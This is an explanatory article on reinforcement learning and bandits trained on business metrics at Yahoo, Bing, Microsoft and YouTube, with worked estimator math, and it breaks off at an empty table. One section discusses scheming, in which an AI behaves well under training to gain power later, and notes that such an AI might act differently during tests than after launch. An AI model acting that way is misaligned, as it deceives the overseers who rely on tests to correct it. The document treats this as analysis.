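# Reinforcement Learning on Business Metrics Before Language Models, and What It Shows About Capable Agents

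## What it means to train a system on a business metric

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a number that scores the results. Its most famous successes came in games, where the number is the score or records a win. Before language models became commercial products, a few companies applied the same methods to business metrics, which are quantities that an organisation measures in its operations and wants to raise or lower. These included clicks, minutes of video watched, advertising sales, fares, trading costs and electricity use.

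### The vocabulary, on a news site

Suppose a news site has five headlines for its top story and must pick one each time a reader opens the front page. The state is what the system knows at that moment (the hour, the device, the reader's location and browsing history). The action is the headline it shows. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the system to earn more reward. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Part of a policy might be "show headline three to sports readers on weekday mornings", though in practice the rule is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers.

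A reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click is a standard choice. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), a study of how to pick articles for individual readers, used this reward and noted that an article's average reward is then exactly its click-through rate, so a system that maximises reward maximises clicks. The reward doesn't measure whether the reader finished the article, believed it or felt cheated by it. An editor who cares about those things has to build them into the reward or track them separately.

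The remaining term is the horizon, meaning how far into the future the rewards credited to an action reach. The site could credit a headline only with the click it gets, or with everything the reader clicks during the visit, or with a month of visits. A common way to set this is to add up rewards with shrinking weights,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a click ten visits from now counts for about 0.35 of a click today. With γ at 0, only the immediate click counts. The engineers choose γ, and the choice can change which headline the system learns to prefer.

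### Predicting, choosing and looking ahead

People often describe any system that "optimises clicks" as reinforcement learning. At least three different kinds of system answer to that description.

The simplest is a supervised model, which learns from labelled examples. The site gives it past records of readers, headlines and whether a click followed, and it learns to estimate the probability of a click. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model that correctly predicts that nobody will click has succeeded. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains that a reinforcement learner is instead trained to bring about the click. With a supervised model, someone still has to turn the predictions into a choice, usually with a hand-written rule such as "show the headline with the highest predicted click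 rate, but not the same topic three times running". Many commercial systems worked this way when the paper was written, and it argues that leaving designers in charge of this last step can lower the risk of the system exploiting a badly specified goal.

A predictor used like this gets results only for the options the system chooses. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016), which describes a decision system built at Microsoft, contrasts this with labelling photographs. Once a person has labelled a picture as a dog, that label is enough to score every possible answer. A site that shows one of five headlines learns how that headline did but nothing about the other four. If it always shows its predicted favourite, it may never find out that the headline it ranked fourth would have done better, however much data it collects.

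Contextual bandits deal with this problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the gambler's problem of finding the best machine without wasting too many coins on the rest. A contextual bandit observes a state, usually called the context, picks one action, and is credited only with that action's immediate reward. It also experiments, and in the simplest scheme the site follows its current best policy 90 per cent of the time and picks a headline at random otherwise, so each of the five headlines gets at least 2 per cent of the traffic. The log records the context, the headline shown, the reward, and the probability with which the system chose that headline. Engineers can later use that probability to correct for some headlines being shown far more often than others.

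*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a bandit problem assumes the probability of the next state does not depend on the current state or the action taken. In the example, the next reader is drawn from the same population whichever headline the site shows now. Gilbert and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring. A learner that cannot represent any effect on its future audience cannot plan one, so in their words the resulting algorithms "are not optimized to be manipulative". But this is only an assumption in the learner's calculations, and real readers may still grow tired or cynical. A bandit trained on clicks can wear out its audience, and its calculations will not attribute that change to the headlines it chose.

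Full reinforcement learning drops the assumption, so actions may change the next state, and the system is credited with rewards that arrive several steps later. In an invented example, 10 per cent of readers click a sensational headline, but only half of those who see it return tomorrow. A sober headline gets clicks from 8 per cent, and 90 per cent of those who see it return. In either case, 8 per cent of returning readers click tomorrow's headline. A bandit compares 0.10 with 0.08 and learns to choose the sensational headline. A learner that counts clicks over both visits, without discounting, compares 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.14 with 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.152 and learns to choose the sober one. A longer horizon does not guarantee good behaviour, though. If the sensational headline had made readers more likely to return and to click the next one, the longer horizon would have favoured it even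 more, and part of the credit would have been for changing the reader.

One common method of learning over several steps, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each pairing of state and action, written Q(s, a). After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the state that followed. Repeated many times, this passes value backwards from later visits to the earlier choices that led to them. The resulting policy can act with apparent foresight even though nothing in it forecasts readers' behaviour or compares possible futures when it picks a headline.

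Practitioners use the term "reinforcement learning" loosely, and often apply it to contextual bandits because these have actions, rewards and a policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) says bandits appear to be the field's most mature technique. Multi-step reinforcement learning is harder to set up, and not every problem needs it. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, advises engineers to check first whether a supervised model or a bandit would suit the problem better. Facebook partly automated this check in its platform for applied reinforcement learning. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Horizon*, describe a tool in the platform that fits a model to the logged data and tests whether actions affect what happens next. They report that it caught many badly formulated problems before anyone spent time training on them.

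### "Online" systems that learned in batches

In online learning, strictly defined, the policy changes after each interaction, which is how people usually picture a learning system. In batch retraining, the policy stays fixed while the system collects logs, and engineers then update it from that data. Between updates, a batch-trained policy still responds immediately to each new reader, because a new reader means a new state, but it chooses its response by the same rule.

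The term "online" can be confusing because it also means "on the internet" or "serving live traffic", and most systems called online in those senses learned in batches. This claim rests on engineers' accounts of their own field, not on a count of systems. *MBCAL* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, states that updating online is typically not achievable in realistic systems. It adds that many then-recent recommenders based on reinforcement learning roughly alternated between collecting user data with a fixed policy and training the next policy on that data. *MUSBO* (2021) describes the same cycle in deployment, where a recommendation policy is trained offline, copied to many servers, and replaced at the next scheduled deployment. Gilbert and colleagues put the practical limit for large models at one retraining a day.

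The data for the first round of training usually comes from whatever system ran before. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how logs from the old control system train an initial policy, which then goes live and produces new logs to train its successor. The policy that was running when the logs were collected is the behaviour policy, and training a new policy on another policy's logs is off-policy learning. Gauci and colleagues report an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a system, for push notifications at Facebook. The reinforcement-learning version at first performed as well as the system it was meant to replace, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on data it had generated itself.

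*The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) compares bandits that learn in batches with bandits that learn after every response, and measures how much reward each loses relative to always choosing the best action. Batching increases the bounds on that loss by a factor that depends on the batch size. The paper also observes that engineers now often choose the batch size for computational convenience rather than on statistical grounds. But batching also gives people time to inspect a fixed policy, estimate its performance from old logs and decide not to launch it. Some systems did not include this pause. The Microsoft service that Agarwal and colleagues built trained and deployed its models continuously, because breaking news could change readers' interests faster than a slow retraining schedule could track.

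### What counts as a case

Many papers apply reinforcement learning to advertising, pricing or energy, but most are poor evidence about what happens when a system optimises a real metric. A useful case must meet three conditions: the reward is measured in the world, the policy's choices shape the data it later learns from, and the system has run in production, where mistakes have real consequences.

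Each requirement excludes a common kind of study. A pricing policy that learned entirely from simulated customers fails the reward requirement, because its designers decided how those customers behave. An advertising policy that was never deployed fails the production requirement, however well it scored on old logs. The middle requirement, a feedback loop between the model's decisions and its training data, is the least obvious. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the example of a bank whose model learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, so each refusal reduces the data available for later training. There is no such loop if the same records would have entered the training set whatever the model decided, or if a policy was trained once on another system's logs and then frozen. A frozen policy may be valuable, but it cannot show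 what repeated optimisation does to a metric or to the people whose behaviour it measures.

That loop can also occur outside reinforcement learning. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) studied ordinary prediction models in live use and proposed detecting unintended loops by adding a little random noise to today's predictions and checking whether later predictions change in response. If they do, the model's output is affecting its own later input. The news site's click predictor, retrained every night on traffic that its own forecasts helped to direct, meets two parts of the test but not the reward part, because its training improves accuracy and does not push a business metric up. The case is borderline, though, because if engineers keep whichever retrained model yields more clicks, people and software together are running a slow version of the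 same loop, which Gilbert and colleagues call "human-driven RL".

Facebook's notification system was clearly trained on business metrics. Gauci and colleagues explain that the platform computes the reward from logged metrics, each multiplied by a weight that an engineer supplies. The A/B test ran on real users, and during the test the policy was retrained on data it had generated.

### Capable agents, and why anyone asks

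These systems now attract interest partly because of capable agents, which are AI systems that can plan over many steps, use general tools and reason about their own situation. A language model with a web browser, an email account and a sales target would be an example if it could work out for itself how to meet the target. The headline chooser, by contrast, has only five possible actions and cannot add new ones.

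Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is, how people train it and who oversees it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI might deceive its trainers, uses the term only for the system's understanding of its training process.

Scheming is behaving well under training or oversight in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith defines it more narrowly, as seeking reward in training in order to gain power afterwards. He distinguishes this from seeking reward with no further aim, which an AI might also do. He judged the probability of scheming to be roughly 25 per cent for a coherently goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability, trained with standard methods on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. This is one person's judgement, and we need to know whether the older commercial systems met any of these conditions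 before their record can count for or against it.

People draw incompatible lessons from the record, and some see it as an early warning. These systems optimized a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wanted, and the proxy became less reliable as a result. Gilbert and colleagues come closest to this view. In their classic example, the social media feed, publishers learned to write clickbait once predicted clicks came to dominate the ranking, and a click became a worse sign of valuable content. This can happen without the software understanding anything, which is why the mechanism might carry over to far more capable systems.

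It is hard to dispute that the record is irrelevant to scheming. A program that ranks headlines cannot deceive its operators, so we can't learn from it whether a machine that could deceive them would. Some people consider the record irrelevant altogether, but this is much less persuasive for badly chosen metrics, which can do damage however capable the learner is.

The remaining interpretation is that the record is reassuring, because companies optimised real metrics for years, with money at stake, and the systems stayed within their bounds. How reassuring this is depends on whether the systems had no tendency to cross those bounds or simply no means of doing so. It also depends on whether outsiders would have heard of trouble, since most public accounts come from the companies that ran the systems. Agarwal and colleagues built their system in response to failures that they and others had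 met in earlier deployments, and they remark in a footnote that such failures typically go unpublished.

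## News and advertising at Yahoo and Microsoft: bandits, logged data and cautious launches

Yahoo faced the headline problem on one of the most visited pages on the internet. In 2009 the main panel of its front page, the Today Module, gave one story a large picture and a summary. Editors kept a pool of about twenty articles and refreshed it every hour. Yahoo's researchers wanted software to choose which article each reader saw in the large slot.

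### LinUCB at Yahoo

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* proposed a rule called LinUCB, from "linear" and "upper confidence bound". It predicts each article's click rate for the current reader, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. The rule can therefore choose an article that few similar readers have seen, in case its true click rate is higher than predicted.

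For every article the system keeps a matrix A, which summarises the readers who have seen it, and a vector b, which summarises the readers who have clicked it. A new article starts with A as the identity matrix and b as all zeros. When a reader arrives, described by a vector x, the system goes through four steps:

1. For each article it estimates a vector of coefficients, θ = A⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls its estimates towards zero when data are scarce.
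2. It gives each article the score θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The first part is the predicted click rate and the second is the bonus, which engineers scale up or down with the number α.
3. It shows the article with the highest score.
4. It records the reward r, then adds xxᵀ to A and rx to b for the article it showed. The numbers for all the other articles stay as they were.

In the simplest case, the system has no information about its readers, so x is just the number 1. Then A is one more than the number of showings, and b is the number of clicks. An established article with 500 clicks from 9,999 showings scores 0.05 + 0.01α. A newer one with 4 clicks from 99 showings scores 0.04 + 0.1α. With α at 0.5, the newer article is shown because it scores 0.09 against 0.055, despite its lower click rate. If readers go on clicking it 4 per cent of the time, its bonus shrinks with each showing, and after roughly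 1,100 showings in total the established article scores higher and is shown again.

Yahoo knew its readers' gender, age band and location, and tracked roughly a thousand categories of past activity on its sites. The team reduced this data to six numbers per reader: a constant and the reader's closeness to each of five groups with similar tastes. In a second version of LinUCB, articles also share some coefficients, so a click on one article adjusts the estimates for similar ones.

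To compare LinUCB with simpler rules, the team used about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009, when Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a small share of visitors. The baseline ignored information about readers and sometimes picked an article at random to experiment. LinUCB got 12.5 per cent more clicks than this baseline, the figure people usually quote.

Much of that gain came from using information about the reader. A rule that experimented at random beat the baseline by 10.8 per cent when given the same six numbers. LinUCB's smarter experimentation mattered more when data were scarce. With only 1 per cent of the visits available for learning, the version with shared coefficients beat the baseline by 20.1 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for random experimentation with the same information.

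All of these figures are estimates from logs. The 12.5 per cent estimate did not require running LinUCB on live readers, so its reliability depends on the method used to score a new policy from old logs.

### Replaying the log

That method is called replay, and Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) studied it in detail in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. It needs a log in which the behaviour policy picked every article with equal probability. The replay program goes through the log one visit at a time and works out which article the new policy would have picked. If that matches the article the reader saw, the program counts the visit and any click, and lets the policy learn from them. Otherwise it discards the visit.

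With K articles in the pool, replay keeps each logged visit with probability 1/K, regardless of the reader or the article the new policy picked. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of what the policy would have met live. But with twenty articles, replay discards 95 per cent of the log, so 40 million logged visits leave only about 2 million for scoring a policy.

The proof assumes that visits are independent draws from a population that doesn't change. On a real front page, editors add and remove articles and the same people keep coming back, so the researchers checked replay against live traffic. For ten days in November 2009, they compared replay's estimates with the click rates of a policy that Yahoo was running. The estimates came close, both article by article and day by day, but only after the researchers counted consecutive views of one article as a single view. They made this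 correction because readers in the live group kept seeing the same winning article, and people plausibly click less on a story they have already passed over.

Policies that learn as they go are harder to test than fixed ones. Li and colleagues give an example with two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody clicks. A bad learning policy picks one by coin toss on the first visit and shows it on every visit after that. Its expected click rate is 50 per cent, but each replay gives either 0 or 100 per cent, however long the log. Averaging many replays would fix this. For the more sensible learning policies the team tried, a single replay already gave fairly stable results.

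The researchers also ran three learning policies live, each on two to three million views a day, and compared the results with replay. Unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, so the live and replayed click rates didn't match. But the gap was about the same for each policy on a given day, which is good evidence that replay can rank policies and weaker evidence that the click rates it predicts are accurate.

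The live policies at Yahoo were also an incomplete case by the standard of the previous section. They learned from the group of visitors who saw random articles, so their own choices had little effect on the data they later learned from.

### Correcting for unequal probabilities

Choosing articles at random gives many readers one they don't want, so most behaviour policies show the articles they rank highest more often than the rest. The inverse-propensity estimate corrects for this imbalance using the recorded probability of each choice, which statisticians call its propensity.

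Take one visit, and suppose this reader would click headline B with probability v. The behaviour policy shows B with probability p. Give the visit a score of r/p if B appeared, where r is again the reward, and a score of 0 if some other headline appeared. The average score is

p × (v/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = v

so p cancels and leaves the click rate we wanted. For any new policy π, averaging over N logged visits gives

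V(π) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1{π(x) = a} · r/p

where a is the headline the log records and 1{π(x) = a} equals 1 when the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 when it would not.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 visits, the site showed B with probability 0.2, and readers clicked B 16 times. The estimate for a policy that always shows B is 16 / 0.2 / 1,000, or 8 per cent. Each click on B counts five times, to stand in for the visits on which B did not appear. That factor of five is the importance weight, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the behaviour policy's. (YouTube later adapted these weights to a system that recommends several videos at once.)

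If the site had shown B with probability 0.01, the estimate would still be right on average, but any single estimate would be close to useless. B would appear about ten times in 1,000 visits, and each click would count a hundred times, moving the estimate by 10 percentage points. If the true click rate is 8 per cent, there is a 45 per cent chance that nobody clicks and the estimate is zero, and a 19 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent or more. For clicks, the standard deviation, a measure of typical error, is √((v/p − v²)/N), where v is the true click rate, p is the probability of showing B and N is the number of visits. It is about 2 percentage points when p is 0.2 and 8.9 when p is 0.01. Reducing it to 2 points again would take about twenty times as many visits. If p is zero, the site never shows B, so no number of visits is enough to estimate its click rate.

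A different approach is to fit a model that predicts the reward for each action and then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. These estimates are much steadier but inherit every mistake in the model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two. Writing m(x, a) for the model's prediction, their doubly robust estimate is

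V(π) ≈ (1/N) Σ [ m(x, π(x)) + 1{π(x) = a} · (r − m(x, a))/p ]

It starts from the model's prediction and, wherever the log happens to contain the new policy's choice, corrects the prediction by the weighted error.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the reward model or the recorded probabilities are right. Its average error is the reward model's error multiplied by the proportional error in the probabilities. In the headline example, if the model's prediction is 2 percentage points too high and the probabilities are off by a tenth, the model alone would miss by 2 points, the inverse-propensity estimate by 0.8, and the doubly robust estimate by 0.2.

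Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification datasets. To imitate a bandit's log, they revealed the result for only one randomly chosen label per example. The reward model alone was badly biased, unlike the other two methods. Of those two, the doubly robust estimate had the smaller error. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, a longer 2015 paper, combined the estimator with a form of replay for policies that keep learning.

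The method reduces error less for clicks than for these datasets. In a classification task the input determines the right answer, so a good model can remove most of the noise, whereas whether a particular reader clicks is largely chance. In the example with p at 0.01, even a perfect forecast of the 8 per cent click rate would only reduce the typical error from 8.9 points to 8.6. The more effective remedy is to show B more often while collecting the data.

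### Bing's advertisements

Engineers who skip these corrections can easily draw the opposite of the correct conclusion from a log. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Each search started an automatic auction among advertisers. A statistical model predicted the probability of a click on each ad, and the system multiplied this by the advertiser's bid to get a score. The ads with the highest scores won the best positions if they cleared a minimum score. In the previous section's terms, this is a supervised predictor with a hand-designed rule applied to its output.

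The team asked whether an attractive ad at the top of the page helps or hurts the ad below it. They took 2,000 pages where the model predicted few clicks on the top ad and 2,000 where it predicted many. Users clicked the second ad on 6.2 per cent of the first group and 7.5 per cent of the second, so a strong top ad seemed to help the ad below it. But when the team also split the pages by the model's prediction for the second ad, the result reversed. With a strong top ad instead of a weak one, the second ad's click rate fell from 5.1 to 4.8 per cent where its predicted rate was low, and from 18.1 to 15.6 per cent where it was high.

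The likely explanation is that people who search with a purchase in mind click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up stronger top ads. But there may be other hidden causes, and splitting the data by one of them could reverse the result again. Randomising the choice removes the problem because the choice then doesn't depend on what the user wanted.

Bottou and colleagues take the example further. Suppose the second ad does lose clicks under a strong top ad, and engineers improve the model to account for this. The model then predicts fewer clicks for second ads on commercial searches, so fewer of those ads clear the minimum score. The system moves the ones that miss it to the sidebar, where people notice them less. Bing probably gets fewer clicks and less money, even though the model is more accurate.

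The paper also describes three feedback loops around the auction. Users who see irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads or switch to other search engines. Advertisers adjust their bids according to what they earn on each click. The ads the system shows determine the data engineers use to train the next model. Because of the first loop, immediate revenue was a poor guide to later revenue, so ad systems had already added terms for relevance and user satisfaction to the scores.

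A/B tests measure only part of this. Engineers can split users at random, but every auction involves several advertisers, and Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time. If a change would lead advertisers to lower their bids, a test that splits only users may not detect this response. Each test also typically takes a couple of months. The paper goes beyond bandit calculations by offering statistical methods for estimating how a small change would shift the balance between the parties.

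### Microsoft's Decision Service

By the middle of the decade the theory was in good shape, but teams kept getting the engineering wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that each use of contextual bandits took a lot of code and that most developers could not implement it correctly. Their Decision Service was a general system that an application could call whenever it had a choice to make. It worked in a loop of four steps:

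1. Explore: choose an action, with some randomness.
2. Log: record the situation, the action and its probability at the moment of choice, and attach the reward when it arrives.
3. Learn: update the policy from the completed records.
4. Deploy: send the new policy back to the application.

The service's largest user was MSN, Microsoft's news site. Editors picked and ranked a few dozen articles, and the service reordered them for each reader to get more clicks on the most prominent slot. It picked an article at random on a third of requests, waited ten minutes for a click, and released a new policy every five minutes. In A/B tests over two weeks, it raised the click rate by more than 25 per cent on one part of the page and by 5.3 per cent on another with ten times the traffic. The editors' ordering was a demanding baseline because it had beaten earlier attempts with machine learning. In early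 2016 MSN made the service the default for all logged-in users.

This deployment meets all three conditions from the previous section. Readers' clicks supplied the reward, the policy's choices affected its next round of data, and the system served tens of millions of people.

Two smaller companies also used the service. Complex, a media site, got over 30 per cent more clicks than with its editors' selection, and TrackRevenue, an advertising company, got 18 per cent more revenue than with a bandit that ignored context. The paper is slightly inconsistent, since its introduction puts every deployment's gain between 14 and 25 per cent, which excludes Complex's result. It was also written by the people who built the service. John Langford is an author of this paper and of the LinUCB, replay and 2011 doubly robust papers, so the four are not fully independent.

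The most unusual part of the paper is its list of bugs the team had met in practice. In a typical one, the service picked an article, an editor locked a breaking story into the slot instead, and the log recorded the editor's story with the probability of the service's choice. Every importance weight computed from that record was then wrong. Another bug involved clickbait, which tends to get its clicks quickly. A system that learns from each click as it arrives favours clickbait for a while, so the Decision Service waited the same ten minutes for clicks on every article.

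To measure the effect of each fault, the team introduced it into a day of good MSN data and compared the performance predicted from the faulty data with the performance on clean data. With correct logs, the two agreed to within 5 per cent.

| Fault | How the team reproduced it | Predicted and actual performance differed by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Some clicks arrive before others | Moved clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 |
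| Wrong probability in the log | Overrode 10 per cent of the choices | 3.0 |
| The choice leaks into the model's input | Added a marker for the chosen article to the training data | 8.7 |
| Reader data change after the choice | Blanked the browsing history in 20 per cent of records | 1.2 |
| Reader data go missing | Removed age and other demographics | 2.4 |

These are bookkeeping errors, and they don't depend on the policy being clever. But a team with the third fault could launch a poor policy believing it was excellent. The fix was mostly to record everything when the policy made each choice and to make every run reproducible, so that engineers could replay it and find where it went wrong.

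Microsoft later turned the approach into a cloud product, Azure Personalizer, which it said built on its research and its own use of Personalizer in Xbox and Windows. Customers' software sent Personalizer a list of options, got one back, and then reported a reward between 0 and 1 that the customer defined. In Apprentice mode, its most cautious feature, users still saw whatever the customer's existing software chose, while Personalizer learned to imitate those choices. Microsoft advised that customers could let Personalizer make the choices itself once it matched the existing software 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

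Apprentice mode is a good way to check that data are flowing and that the inputs are useful. But a learner that only imitates can't do better than the software it copies, and Microsoft warned customers not to use the mode to judge how much Personalizer would improve results. The mode also can't show much about how the policy will behave once it starts to experiment.

Microsoft stopped accepting new customer installations of Personalizer on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. In the notice in *Personalizer terminology*, Microsoft recommends an open-source replacement called learning-loop but gives no reason for the retirement, so the retirement is weak evidence about how well the method worked.

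### Launching in stages

A staged launch extends a new policy to more users only as evidence for it builds up. It usually starts with an estimate of the policy's performance from logs, then moves to a small share of live traffic and an A/B test against the current system. During the test, the team watches the target metric and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the target improves. After launch, the team may keep a holdback group, a small random set of users who stay on the old system for months, to measure effects that appear slowly. If something goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous policy.

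The Yahoo and Microsoft teams document the early stages well. Yahoo planned to let bandits experiment in a small "learning bucket" of front-page traffic and show everyone else the article with the best current estimate. MSN ran A/B tests before launch, and Agarwal and colleagues report that visits per user and average visit length held steady or improved while clicks went up. These served as guardrail metrics, and the result eases the concern about clickbait. However, it covers only two weeks, and Bottou and colleagues considered a couple of months normal for a test.

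There is less evidence for the later stages. MSN moved all its logged-in users to the new system, which suggests that it kept no holdback group among them. The Decision Service could continuously estimate how a policy compared with a safe alternative, and Agarwal and colleagues note that this would allow automatic rollback. When they wrote their paper, several customers planned to install alerts based on these estimates, but none had them in production. Even if the old policy is restored, readers who have given up on the site may not return, and advertisers who have cut their bids may not raise them again.

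Theorists have tried to turn this caution into guarantees. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to experiment without ever falling far behind its current default. Their method tracks what it has earned and what the default would have earned. It tries something new only if, on a pessimistic estimate, its total would still be at least 1 − α times the default's. Here α is now the share of earnings that the company is willing to risk. Otherwise the method uses the default. With high probability, its total never drops below that floor, even early on, when it has the least data.

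With α at 0.1, and assuming that an untested headline might get no clicks, the method can at first experiment on one visit in ten. It can experiment more as evidence shows that the new headline does better than that. The main version of the guarantee requires each option's average reward to stay constant.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for batch learning. The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance and a tolerable probability of error, say 5 per cent. The algorithm uses one part of the log to find a promising policy and another part, with importance weights, to test whether that policy meets the minimum. If the test fails, the algorithm returns no policy. The chance that it returns a policy below the minimum is then at most 5 per cent.

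This method handles sequences of decisions by multiplying the importance weights from each step. A weight of five on each of ten steps gives a product of nearly ten million, so a strict guarantee over a long horizon can require an enormous log. Other statistical tests need less data, but their guarantees are only approximate. The method also needs accurate probabilities for the old policy's choices, and an editor's override makes those probabilities inaccurate.

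Neither method appears in the accounts of the Yahoo and MSN systems. Wu and colleagues tested theirs in synthetic environments. Thomas and colleagues included a digital marketing problem that drew on real data, which is closer to practice but is not a live launch. The Decision Service used the plain inverse-propensity estimate.

Both guarantees also assume that the world after launch resembles the world in the data, and news changes quickly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN traffic and ran it without updates. On the second day it got 73 per cent of the clicks of a policy trained on that day's traffic, and on the third day 46 per cent. A floor calculated from the first day's log, even if calculated perfectly, would have meant little by the third. Staged launches handle this better because they keep measuring the policy on current readers. They assume that a policy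 behaves the same way during a test as after it, which is safe for a headline ranker but may not hold for a capable agent.

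## YouTube's watch-time recommender

Yahoo's software chose among about twenty articles, and Microsoft's reordered a few dozen. YouTube's recommender chooses from millions of videos, most viewers have seen only a tiny fraction of them, and each page needs several at once. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google applied reinforcement learning under these conditions.

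Until 2012, YouTube's recommendation algorithm optimized for views, and video makers inflated their view counts with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails. The company then gave more weight to watch time to encourage videos that people would finish, according to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Within weeks, total watch time was growing even as views fell.

YouTube recommends videos in two stages. First, many candidate generators each pick a shortlist from the whole collection. A separate ranking model then scores the shortlisted videos, which determines what viewers see on the homepage or beside the video they are watching. Chen and colleagues built one of the candidate generators.

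### From viewing history to nominations

The system summarises each viewer as a list of numbers, the state s. After each interaction, a recurrent neural network updates s by combining its previous value with the latest video and details such as the device and the time.

Every video a has its own list of numbers, v_a. The policy turns these into probabilities with a formula called a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(s·v_a / T) / Σ exp(s·v_b / T)

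The sum runs over every video b, so the probabilities add up to 1. A video gets a high probability when its numbers match the viewer's. The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Summing over millions of videos would take too long, so the system uses a sample in training and a fast search for the best matches when it recommends videos.

The learning rule is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth, whereas REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. For each choice in the log, it changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

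R · ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the chosen video more likely, and R is the discounted reward that followed. A video that led to an hour of viewing therefore gets a bigger push than one that led to a minute. Videos that nobody clicked earn nothing and get no push, so they lose probability only as others gain it. Chen and colleagues say that the reward reflects several kinds of user activity, but they don't publish the formula. The main outcome they report is view time, the time users spend watching videos.

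### Correcting for older recommenders

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained also chose the videos in the log. This was rarely true at YouTube, because new data arrived only every few hours, the policy changed many times before the next version went live, and much of the log came from other recommenders. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the importance weight π(a|s)/β(a|s), where π is the policy being trained and β is the behaviour policy, which chose the logged videos.

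They show what happens without the correction in a simulation with ten items. Item 1 pays a reward of 1, item 2 pays 2, and so on up to 10. The old policy prefers the worst items, picking item i with probability (11 − i)/55, so it picks item 1 about 18 per cent of the time and item 10 less than 2 per cent. Uncorrected REINFORCE pushes each item in proportion to its reward and to how often it appears in the log. It settles on probabilities proportional to the product of the two:

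i × (11 − i) / 220

The new policy chooses the best and worst items equally often, each 4.5 per cent of the time (10/220). It chooses items 5 and 6 most often, at 13.6 per cent each. Its average reward is 5.5 per choice, up from 4 under the old policy but the same as choosing items at random. With the correction, the policy learns to choose item 10 every time, for a reward of 10.

One complication in the real system was that each choice affects later ones. An exact correction therefore multiplies the weights of all the later steps, and the product can become enormous. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current choice, which made the updates much steadier but introduced a small bias.

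The other was that, unlike at Microsoft, nobody had recorded the old probabilities. YouTube's logs came from many recommenders that the team didn't control, some of which were deterministic. So the team trained a second softmax to predict which video the mixture of recommenders would show a given viewer. It uses the same viewer summary as the main policy, but its training can't alter that summary. If one recommender always shows a viewer video A and another always shows video B, the estimate splits the probability between A and B according to how often each appears.

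This makes off-policy learning possible without cooperation from the other teams, but any error in the estimate makes the weights wrong too. Rarely shown videos can also get very large weights, so the team capped the weights at e³, or about 20. A video that the new policy would pick 1 per cent of the time and the old ones 0.01 per cent would have a weight of 100 without the cap, but gets about 20 with it. The cap reduces noise but adds some bias against videos that the old recommenders rarely showed.

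### Choosing a page of videos

The correction so far leads to the best single video, but the system has to nominate a set. Suppose it draws K times from the policy and removes duplicates. A video with probability p then appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chen and colleagues train the policy to raise the reward from the whole set. By the chain rule, this multiplies each update by the derivative of that expression with respect to p:

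K(1 − p)^(K−1)

With K at 16, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video with p at 0.01 and about 0.56 for one with p at 0.2. The first video appears in the set only 15 per cent of the time, so raising its probability helps a lot. The second already appears 97 per cent of the time, so raising its probability further would mostly take room from other videos. The multiplier falls below 1 once p passes about 0.17.

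A second simulation again has ten items, but one has a reward of 10, one has a reward of 9, and the rest have a reward of 1. The system can recommend two. The ordinary correction gives nearly all the probability to the best item, so the resulting policy hardly reflects how much better the second item is than the other eight. The top-K correction gives the second item a large share. The best policy under the top-K formula gives 53 per cent to the first item, 47 per cent to the second and nothing to the others.

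The derivation assumes that a viewer interacts with at most one video in the set, and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others shown with it. Under the second assumption, sixteen near-copies of a viewer's favourite video are as good as a varied page. The later ranking stage can take variety into account, but this policy's training objective doesn't reward it.

### The live tests

Chen and colleagues tested each part of the system on real YouTube users, in experiments that ran for several days while the models kept training on new data.

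| Change | Comparison | View time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
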